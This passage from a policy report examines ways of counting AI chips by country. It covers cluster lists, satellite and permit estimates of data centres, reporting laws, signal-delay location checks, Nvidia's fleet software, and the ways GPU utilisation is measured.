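The researchers estimate that their list covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Companies that sell or rent chips have some reason to advertise their clusters, but Google and Apple can keep quiet about theirs. For China, the researchers compared their list with national totals from the market research firm IDC and again got 10 to 20 per cent. IDC's total rose by about 75 per cent during 2024, so the later fall in the number of Chinese cloud regions with AI chips is a poor guide to the country's stock.

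Pilz and colleagues suggest that each country's true capacity is probably five to ten times what the list shows. The same range can apply to every country only if the list contains a similar share of each one's chips. Outside China, they had no reliable national total to test that assumption against, and they think the list covers government systems much better than company ones. Suppose it contains 80 per cent of Norland's 10,000 chips, all in public supercomputers, and 10 per cent of Sudland's 100,000, all in company fleets. The list then shows 8,000 chips for Norland and 10,000 for Sudland. Multiplying both by seven gives 56,000 for Norland, more than five times the true number, and 70,000 for Sudland, 30 per cent too few.

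Trends over time have the same weakness. China's share of the computing power in the list rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the peak was real or a result of limited data.

Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries because Epoch AI, which hosts the list, removes their names and links and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A cluster of 14,000 chips, for example, would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI does this to protect its sources, because some Chinese websites that earlier reports cited were later censored or replaced with malware. It has since retired the list and sends readers to its database of data centres.

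### From megawatts to chips

A very large data centre is hard to hide, even if its owner keeps it out of the news. Its chips give off so much heat that cooling equipment usually covers the roof or the ground around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI has used such images since November 2025, when it published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, this gives an estimate of the power available for computing, or IT power. Permits provide a separate check, because data centres normally need an air quality permit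 for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and size.

The images show seven cooling towers with two fans each at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's model uses these to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

The public evidence on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is enough to work through the rest of the calculation. The site has eight buildings, and Oracle owns the chips.

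1. *Power of a building.* Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.
2. *Power for computing.* Cooling and electrical losses take part of this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts of IT power for the site, or 103 per building.
3. *Power per chip.* A B200 in the servers used here draws about 1,200 watts. The processors, memory and networking around it raise the total by a factor of 1.74, to about 2,090 watts.
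4. *Number of chips.* 103 million watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 49,300 chips per building, or about 394,000 for the site.
5. *H100-equivalents.* In these servers the B200 reaches about 5,000 trillion operations per second, slightly more than in its standard version. So 394,000 × (5,000 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 995,000.

Epoch AI's own estimate is 1,019,000, which assumes that some of the chips are the newer B300. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the developer, Crusoe, has disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, which is within 2 per cent of the number in step 4. Epoch AI probably used Crusoe's disclosures when it chose 147 megawatts, so this match is weaker confirmation than an independent figure would be. Starting from 190 megawatts would have given almost 64,000 chips per building.

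Few sites have a disclosed chip count. For most, Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the chips its owner was buying one quarter before it opened. This assumption matters because chips differ widely in how much computing they do per megawatt. The table compares five sites using Epoch AI's database entries from late 2026, including *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
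|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Amazon's site uses the most electrical power but has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 or Abilene. A megawatt at Horinger supports less than 40% as much computing as a megawatt at Abilene, which helps explain why China's share of the world total is larger when measured in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents.

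An analyst also has to decide when a building starts to count. In March 2026, images of Horinger's Building 4 showed a crane overhead and no water vapour above the cooling towers, so Epoch AI left it out. Epoch AI added it in May, when images showed cars parked in front and coloured streaks on the fans, which indicate that the fans were turning. It added another building in August, and the estimate for the site rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in three months. Turning fans do not show how many racks are full, so Epoch AI assumes about 76 per cent, the reported occupancy rate for the wider Horinger district.

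The same judgement has a larger effect at Abilene. At one stage Epoch AI counted 509,000 H100-equivalents there, leaving out four of the eight buildings because they had roofs but it could not confirm that they were running. Those four buildings hold nearly half as many H100-equivalents as all Chinese companies together legally owned at the end of 2025.

Counts based on announced plans are less reliable than counts based on completed buildings. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft has since taken up a 900-megawatt project next door. A count based on the original plan would have assigned the capacity to the wrong company and perhaps got the amount wrong.

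Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values it could find. But it had adjusted the model using those same values, so errors may be larger for new sites. More broadly, it estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time, so if the model gives 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

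Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders would struggle to check which ranking is right, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

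In late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. This is a far larger share than the old cluster list covered. The range is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from sales.

### Chips and countries that stay out of sight

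The three methods have different gaps, so a chip that is missing from one count may appear in another.

| Where the chips are | Cloud catalogues | List of clusters | Images and permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds, for rent | Type and place, no quantity | If someone has published details | If the site is large |
| Private fleets of large companies | No | If someone has published details | If the site is large |
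| Public supercomputers | No | Usually | Rarely |
| Small local cloud companies | Mostly no | Mostly no | No |
| Companies' own server rooms | No | No | No |
| Secret military systems | No | No | Perhaps the building, not its use |

Small sites are probably the most important gap. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Some bigger sites are also hard to count, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings.

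Combining the methods would fill some gaps but risk double counting. A cloud region in Virginia and a data centre photographed there may be the same building, and the catalogue gives no address.

These methods describe the United States best, because much of its computing power is in enormous sites, local governments often put permits online, and companies announce their projects to investors. Malaysia is also easier to describe than most countries, at least for its largest sites, since one data centre in Johor Bahru has 473 megawatts of IT power and ranks fifth in the database. Even so, observers cannot tell from the buildings who is renting the chips.

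Chips in China are harder to count this way because Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and some give one total for several sites. Satellites can photograph data centres in Horinger just as clearly as those in Abilene, but the images don't fill these gaps. The cluster list contained 3 per cent of the Nvidia Hopper chips attributed to ByteDance and none of those attributed to Tencent.

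Any of the three can be badly wrong for small countries. Finland's public supercomputer would be easy to find in a list of clusters, but a country whose chips are in company server rooms could appear to have none. At Abilene's efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents need only about 40 megawatts, which a country could divide among a dozen ordinary-looking buildings. Epoch AI's database might then miss the country's entire stock, even though it accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced.

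## Surveys, reporting duties and chip location checks

Operators can count their own chips, including those that outside observers miss. A government can ask operators how many chips they have, require them to report the number, or require a technical check of each chip's location.

### What operators know about their own machines

In March and April 2022, the OECD's expert group ran an online survey of people who knew about AI compute. It asked them, among other things, whether they or their organisation measured how much AI compute they had. Of those who answered, 27 per cent had metrics and tools in place, 22 per cent used some metrics but not regularly, 31 per cent had none, and 20 per cent did not know.

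Only 78 of the survey's 118 respondents answered this question, so the 27 per cent were about 21 people. Even with a random sample of 78, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 37 per cent, and this sample was not random. If none of the 40 people who skipped the question measured their compute, the share among all respondents would be 18 per cent.

About 37 per cent of respondents worked in the private sector, 30 per cent in academia and 20 per cent in government, and nearly two thirds belonged to organisations with more than 250 people. Thirty-eight per cent came from the United States and Canada, 5 per cent from Asia and 2 per cent from Africa. The survey counted each respondent equally, whether they had one workstation or a million chips, so it can't show what share of the world's chips their owners have counted. If a single hyperscaler was among the 21 respondents who measured,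 those 21 may have held nearly all the chips in the sample.

The OECD called the results preliminary, and they predate the rush for chips that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Asked about barriers to getting AI compute, 44 per cent of respondents named cost and only 13 per cent named availability. About half reported trouble getting enough compute, and about half either did not measure how much they had or did not know whether they measured it. Organisations in this last group would often have no baseline for telling a planner how much more they need.

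### What the law makes operators report

Four legal duties have come closest to a count of AI chips, and a fifth is before the US Congress.

| Instrument | Who reports | Above what size | What they report | Who sees it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | Owners of large clusters | 10^20 operations per second at one site | Location and total computing power | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
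| US data centre energy surveys | Operators chosen for the survey | Set by the survey | Mainly energy use | Energy statisticians; the public sees totals | Pilot stage |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centre owners and operators | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Energy, water, waste heat, IT power | European Commission and governments; the public sees totals | In force, yearly |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models | 10^25 FLOP of training | Compute and energy used for a model | European Commission | In force |
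| US Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | Set by type of chip | Location, signs of diversion | Commerce Department | In the final defence bill, awaiting a vote |

None of the first four asks for a number of chips. The American order came nearest. President Biden signed it in October 2023 and based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large cluster had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was high. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed it works out to

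10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s

But the order did not say which number format to use. An H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so the threshold could also mean about 101,000 chips, and the owner of a 60,000-chip cluster could have concluded either that it had to report or that it didn't. A company with five separate sites of 40,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report under either reading. Newer chips are faster, so about 22,000 B200s would reach the threshold at their 8-bit speed.

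President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it. California's 2025 frontier AI law adopted the order's model threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training but placed no matching duty on cluster owners.

The EU AI Act also ties its reporting duties to models. A developer must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and must state in its technical documentation how much compute the training used. Neither requirement reveals how many chips the developer has. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which could be 2,900 chips for 100 days or 29,000 chips for 10 days. The developer may also have rented all of the chips in another country.

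Energy law covers much smaller sites. The 2023 EU directive applies to every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. At the 2,090 watts per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for Abilene, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 240 B200s. A cluster of the same chips would have needed about 46 megawatts to reach the American threshold, more than ninety times as much. Operators send their figures to a European database every year, and the third round was due on 15 May 2026. But they report AI clusters in the same way as other servers, such as those that process a bank's payments.

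The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistical agency, regularly surveys power companies, which report their sales by type of customer. Most data centres fall into the commercial category with offices and shops, so their electricity use is not shown separately. In 2026 the EIA began pilot surveys of data centres themselves. A full national survey would greatly improve estimates of how much electricity they use, but analysts would still have to work out how many AI chips they contain.

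### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a country's data centres report using 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a year. Dividing by the year's 8,760 hours gives an average of 100 megawatts. An analyst then has to make three assumptions, and the table shows a low and a high version of each.

| Step | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average power of the data centres | 100 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
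| Share that reaches the computers | 67% | 91% |
| Share of that used by AI servers | 10% | 60% |
| Average power per chip, with its share of the server | 2,000 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Accelerators | 3,350 | 54,600 |

The high figure is sixteen times the low one, although both start from the same accurate energy report. The share that reaches the computers depends on cooling, and both values are plausible for real buildings. The AI share would be near 10 per cent in a country whose data centres mostly run websites and company databases, and could be 60 per cent or higher in one with a few new AI sites. For power per chip, 2,000 watts is close to a B200 at full load, and 1,000 watts would fit H100s that are not always busy.

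In H100-equivalents the gap shrinks to about sevenfold, because the column with fewer chips assumes newer ones. The 3,350 B200s match about 7,600 H100s.

European operators report the energy used by their computers separately, so an analyst there does not have to assume how much goes to cooling. The estimated number of chips is still uncertain by a factor of twelve. If operators also reported how much of the energy went to AI servers, only the factor of two from power per chip would remain. To remove that too, a ministry would have to ask for each chip's model and average power draw, and it would be simpler to ask for the number of chips.

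Year-to-year changes in electricity use are also hard to interpret. If AI servers use 20 per cent more electricity than the year before, their owner may have bought more chips or kept the old ones busier. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so no estimate based on energy reports can include them.

### Checking a location by signal delay

Reports and surveys rely on what operators choose to disclose. A location check tests whether a chip is where its operator says it is. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time a chip takes to reply to a signal limits how far away it can be.

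A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows which chip is replying, and returns it. The server measures how long this took. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

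If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds over optical fibre, it is at most 600 kilometres away. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit would be 900 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is much less informative, because the chip could be 4,000 kilometres away or in Singapore on a slow network. Replies to servers in several known locations narrow the area, because the chip must be within reach of all of them.

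Relaying the signal from China through a machine in Singapore only makes the reply slower. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, finds the method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. The paper also concludes that software alone could do the job and that it would be fairly cheap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the American bill, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, the mainland city just across the border. The method would therefore miss a shipment across that border, which the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were waiting to cross.

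The method has other weaknesses. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply promptly on behalf of a chip in China. Chips that are unpowered or on a closed network don't reply at all. Suppose suppliers have sent Norland 10,000 chips. When the regulator runs the check, 7,000 reply fast enough to be in Norland, 500 reply too slowly to be located and 2,500 don't reply. The regulator knows at least 7,000 are in service there. The 2,500 that don't reply could be broken, in crates, on a closed military network or in another country, and the regulator would have to visit to find out which.

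In September 2026, CSET recommended using signal checks to verify where chips are, with physical inspections to follow up the leads. It compared location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and preferred this combination to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in. Signal checks also get cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET expects such a system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. It also warns that the system has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

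CSET argues that one body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. This could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls), the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent operator certified by the bureau would run the servers. The body's records would help with enforcement, and it could also use them to count chips by country with little extra work. IAPS also suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry.

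The total would still be a count by location. As an article in Tech Policy Press objects, a GPU in a Singapore server might be running regional cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case. The article also argues that location tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in layered and often opaque systems. That argument is less convincing, since the chip itself sends the signed reply, however many companies stand between its maker and its user. It applies better to ownership, which nobody can determine from a signal.

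### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already offers its customers a free, optional tool that does part of this work. The company announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and has since released it generally. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The portal shows how busy the customer's GPUs are, worldwide or in "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. The software can read data from the machines but can't change how they run.

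The readings cover power, temperature and network links as well as the chips themselves, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check it. Nvidia says the main functions include an inventory of the customer's chips, health alerts and attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered. The monitoring works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation excludes Hopper, so owners of H100s or H200s, which are Hopper chips, can list them in the portal without this check.

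A customer that installs the software everywhere gets a running count of its chips by site, the kind of count that only about 21 people in the OECD's survey might have been able to supply. The arrangement does not send that count to any government. Nvidia hosts the portal but sees only the chips that customers enrol, and smugglers have no reason to enrol theirs, as Tom's Hardware also points out. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

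Google may have gone further with its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its TPUs in all its data centres to guard against theft. A company can track chips in its own buildings much more easily than chips that have passed through resellers.

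### Where the American bills stand

American export officials have "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is Congress's main attempt to change this. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his bill covered the two export classes that contain advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Eight House members introduced their version the same month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

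The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, or transferred within or between foreign countries. Any one of roughly four options would be enough, including a signal check or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrived.

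The count depends heavily on which option the department chooses. An on-site inventory includes chips still in crates, while a signal check counts only the chips that reply. Either could meet the one-year deadline, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could put in place in about a year.

The law would still leave large gaps. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, or chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Chips exported before the deadline would be covered only if they moved again. That last gap would shrink quickly as new chips made up a growing share of the stock.

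The Chip Security Act spent a year and a half in committees, then moved quickly. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House's final version includes the Act and two other export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved all three the week before. Both parties had become more willing to act after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days, so on 9 December the duty was close to becoming law but not yet in force. The year before, Nvidia had led a successful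 lobbying effort to remove a different chip measure from the annual defence bill.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the package would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Licence applications might reveal some of the computing power that foreign companies rent.

### Operators' objections and the replies

Companies that oppose mandatory reporting or tracking mostly cite trade secrets, security and cost. The concern about trade secrets has merit. If competitors knew how many chips a developer had, and of which generation, they could estimate how large a model the developer could train next. Suppliers could use the same information to judge how badly the developer needed more chips.

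The usual response to concerns about trade secrets is to keep companies' filings confidential and publish only national totals. The European energy database works this way, and the directive also lets operators withhold trade secrets from what they publish about their own sites. But a total conceals each company's figure only if enough companies are included. If Norland has two operators and the ministry publishes a total of 12,000 chips, the operator with 7,000 can work out that the other has 5,000. Statistical offices therefore suppress totals based on too few companies. For AI chips, this could leave many small countries without a published figure, though their governments would still have the number for their own planning.

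Operators of large computing sites can also challenge a survey in court. In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas industry association sued, a judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about whether the agency had justified skipping the usual public comment period. The case suggests that a government that rushes a survey may end up with no data, though it doesn't show that a data centre survey would fail.

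Security worries take two forms. A file listing every large cluster and its contents would be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries, which is a reason to store it carefully and collect only what the purpose requires. Tracking software could also open a way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would be transparent, run under the owner's control and use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing fleet management. It also quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. But the group wants the bill to pass, and software that answers outside requests needs protection like any other. Foreign buyers may also doubt these assurances. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back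 doors in the H20.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. This is one supporter's recollection, but it is consistent with the software Nvidia has since released.

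The burden of reporting is easier to limit than that of tracking. Companies already list expensive equipment for their accounts and insurers, so an annual return with the number and model of accelerators would add little work for a large operator. A threshold can exempt small operators altogether, but it leaves their chips uncounted. In a hypothetical country with two sites of 30,000 chips each and 200 server rooms of 100 chips each, a server room would need 209 kilowatts at 2,090 watts per chip. A rule that starts at 500 kilowatts would therefore cover both large sites and none of the server rooms. It would exempt 200 of 202 operators but miss 20,000 of 80,000 chips, a quarter of the national total. This would not matter to an official looking for clusters big enough to train a frontier model, but an official who wants to know what computing power universities and small firms have would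 need a sample survey of the small sites to fill the gap.

Public machines raise fewer of these problems because taxpayers have paid for them. South Korean agencies, for example, have disclosed to parliament how many GPUs they hold and how they use them.

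## Measurements of how busy installed chips are

An operator may know how many chips it has but not how much work they do. In a fleet of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, 93 per cent of the chips were assigned to jobs, but the median job answering live requests kept its chips only 6 per cent busy. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from the same six months of records. People in the industry call both figures "utilisation", and use the word for at least two other quantities.

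### Four readings from one chip

The allocation rate is the easiest to obtain, because the scheduler (the program that hands out chips to jobs) records it anyway:

allocation rate = chip-hours assigned to jobs ÷ chip-hours available

It does not measure what happens on the chip afterwards. For that, many operators look at the "GPU utilization" reading in Nvidia's standard software. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels were running. A kernel is a piece of work that a program sends to the GPU.

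time in use = time with at least one kernel running ÷ total time

This reading can be far too flattering, because a GPU contains many units that work side by side. Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, and an A100 has 108 of them. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that a job using just one of the 108 can still show up as 100 per cent. A third measure, SM activity, avoids this by averaging over the units:

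SM activity = average number of units with work ÷ number of units

Nvidia counts a unit as active even while its work is waiting for data from memory. It advises that activity of at least 80 per cent is necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and that activity below 50 per cent probably means ineffective use.

For training, engineers often prefer model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which compares the arithmetic that the model needed with the chip's rated maximum:

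MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ rated FLOP/s

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic.

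Suppose an H100 spends 100 minutes training a model with 8 billion parameters. For five of those minutes, it has nothing to run because it is waiting for other machines. During the other 95, an average of 83 of its 132 units have work. It processes an average of 7,200 tokens per second over the full 100 minutes.

| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 100 minutes ÷ 100 minutes | 100% |
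| Time in use | 95 minutes ÷ 100 minutes | 95% |
| SM activity | 0.95 × 83 ÷ 132 | 60% |
| MFU | 7,200 × 6 × 8 billion ÷ 989 trillion | 35% |

No real training job comes close to the rated maximum, so an MFU of 35 per cent doesn't mean that somebody else could use the other 65 per cent. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an MFU of 35 to 50 per cent as healthy.

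MFU also depends on which rated maximum is used. The 989 trillion in the table is the H100's rated speed for 16-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI uses for H100-equivalents, the same chip doing the same work would have an MFU of 17 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia saw this effect on a training run with 6,144 GPUs. Engineers switched the run from a mix of number formats to 16-bit numbers only, to trace faults. Each chip worked at roughly the same pace, but MFU rose because the rated maximum was lower.

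Even a single measure can give different figures depending on which parts of a run it covers. In an example from Nvidia, one workload's SM activity was 70 per cent over the whole run, 77 per cent over the periods when the GPU was busy, and 79 per cent over the samples that showed any activity.

### Cast AI's 5 per cent

The lowest widely reported figure for average GPU utilisation is 5 per cent, from the *State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* by the software company Cast AI (2026). Kubernetes is a program that distributes software over a group of machines, which its users call a cluster even if it is a few ordinary servers with no fast network between them. Cast AI analysed "tens of thousands" of these clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Press reports give the number as 23,000, including *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026). The GPU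 data run from January 2025 to April 2026, and Cast AI collected them before the organisations running the clusters switched on its tools for reducing waste.

It is unclear which measure the 5 per cent refers to. Cast AI says it means that organisations have roughly 20 times as much GPU capacity as their workloads consume at any moment. But the report later also uses "GPU utilization" for a figure that rises from around 100 per cent to between 200 and 300 per cent when several jobs share each GPU. A chip cannot be in use for more than 100 per cent of the time, so that figure must measure something else, perhaps the number of GPUs jobs have requested divided by the number that exist.

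The weighting could matter just as much. Cast AI calls the 5 per cent an average across clusters, and if each cluster counted equally, a few large, busy ones would hardly affect it. The best fleet in the report is a cluster of 136 H200s running at 49 per cent. If a sample contained that cluster and 99 others, each with a single GPU at 4.5 per cent, utilisation would average 5 per cent across clusters but 30 per cent across GPUs.

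Cast AI sells software that raises utilisation, so it benefits when customers believe that theirs is low. In its press release, the company calls automatic optimisation "the only rational response" to rising costs. The sample probably also leans towards wasteful systems, because a company that already uses its GPUs well has less reason to connect them to such a service. It is also not a sample of AI laboratories. Most of the customers that Cast AI names are ordinary businesses, such as BMW, Cisco and Swisscom, though it also names the AI company Hugging Face.

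Cast AI's report covers millions of computing resources of all kinds, including ordinary processors and memory. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* overstated this by putting "Millions of GPUs" in its headline.

The report is still decent evidence that many businesses leave rented GPUs idle for most of the day. Debo Ray, founder of the infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld about a similar case, in which a customer had 96 GPUs allocated at 23 per cent utilisation and 31 copies of a program sat idle for 22 hours a day (*FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*). Ray said teams complain of waiting for GPUs when their own company has spare ones they don't know about.

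### Assigned chips and working chips

A university cluster appears to do far better. *Utilization*, a public web page about the University of Chicago's research cluster, gives an allocation rate of 77.7 per cent for the year to date, excluding hours when hardware was broken or under maintenance. Since 94.6 per cent of installed GPU-hours were available, the rate for all installed GPUs is 0.777 × 0.946, or 73.5 per cent. The cluster delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours, left roughly 230,000 unassigned and lost about 60,000 to downtime.

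The page carries a warning that these hours are "Allocated, not measured". The scheduler records that it assigned a GPU to a job, but not whether the GPU did any work, and the university has not yet installed the software to measure that. Chicago's 77.7 per cent and Cast AI's 5 per cent could therefore both be true of the same machines.

Sheinberg and colleagues used software that recorded SM activity, the share of a GPU's computing units in use, ten times a second on a Princeton University research cluster with 319 A100s. They analysed ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 people submitted 7,399 jobs. On average, only 29 per cent of the cluster's computing units and 16 per cent of its GPU memory were in use. Yet the median job that asked for more than one GPU waited two days to start, and the median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours.

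Very little of this was due to people who reserved a GPU and never touched it, since wholly idle jobs took up only 2.8 per cent of the reserved GPU time. Mostly, jobs used a small part of the chip they held. Half of them averaged less than 5 per cent SM activity. (That figure counts a one-minute test the same as a job that ran for days. Among jobs longer than eight hours, a third averaged more than 50 per cent.)

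On Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about three quarters of jobs kept their GPUs in use for half of the running time or less, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025). Each job gets whole machines with four GPUs apiece, so a program written for one GPU can't average more than 25 per cent use, even if it keeps that GPU busy throughout.

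The Alibaba study covers far more chips than either of these. The chips include at least a dozen models from several makers, and they run jobs from 81 departments. High-priority jobs, which no other job may interrupt, held 68 per cent of the GPUs on average. Low-priority jobs, which run at a discount and can be interrupted, brought the total to 93 per cent.

Alibaba's low readings come mostly from online inference, the running of finished models for users who are waiting for an answer. This is the largest type of work in the fleet, and it had the 6 per cent median SM utilisation mentioned above. Generative AI models, such as chatbots, used 94 per cent of the GPU memory but only 5 per cent of the computing units. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, used 20 per cent of the memory and 6 per cent of the computing units. Utilisation also varied between models, and Alibaba's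 own popular Qwen models reached a median of 26 per cent.

These percentages may be too high. Alibaba's monitoring program queries the GPU's driver every 20 seconds. If it collects Nvidia's standard reading, the 6 per cent is the share of time the GPU was doing any work, and the share of its units at work is lower. But the study leaves out the training of the largest models from scratch, which typically runs on separate clusters and keeps chips much busier.

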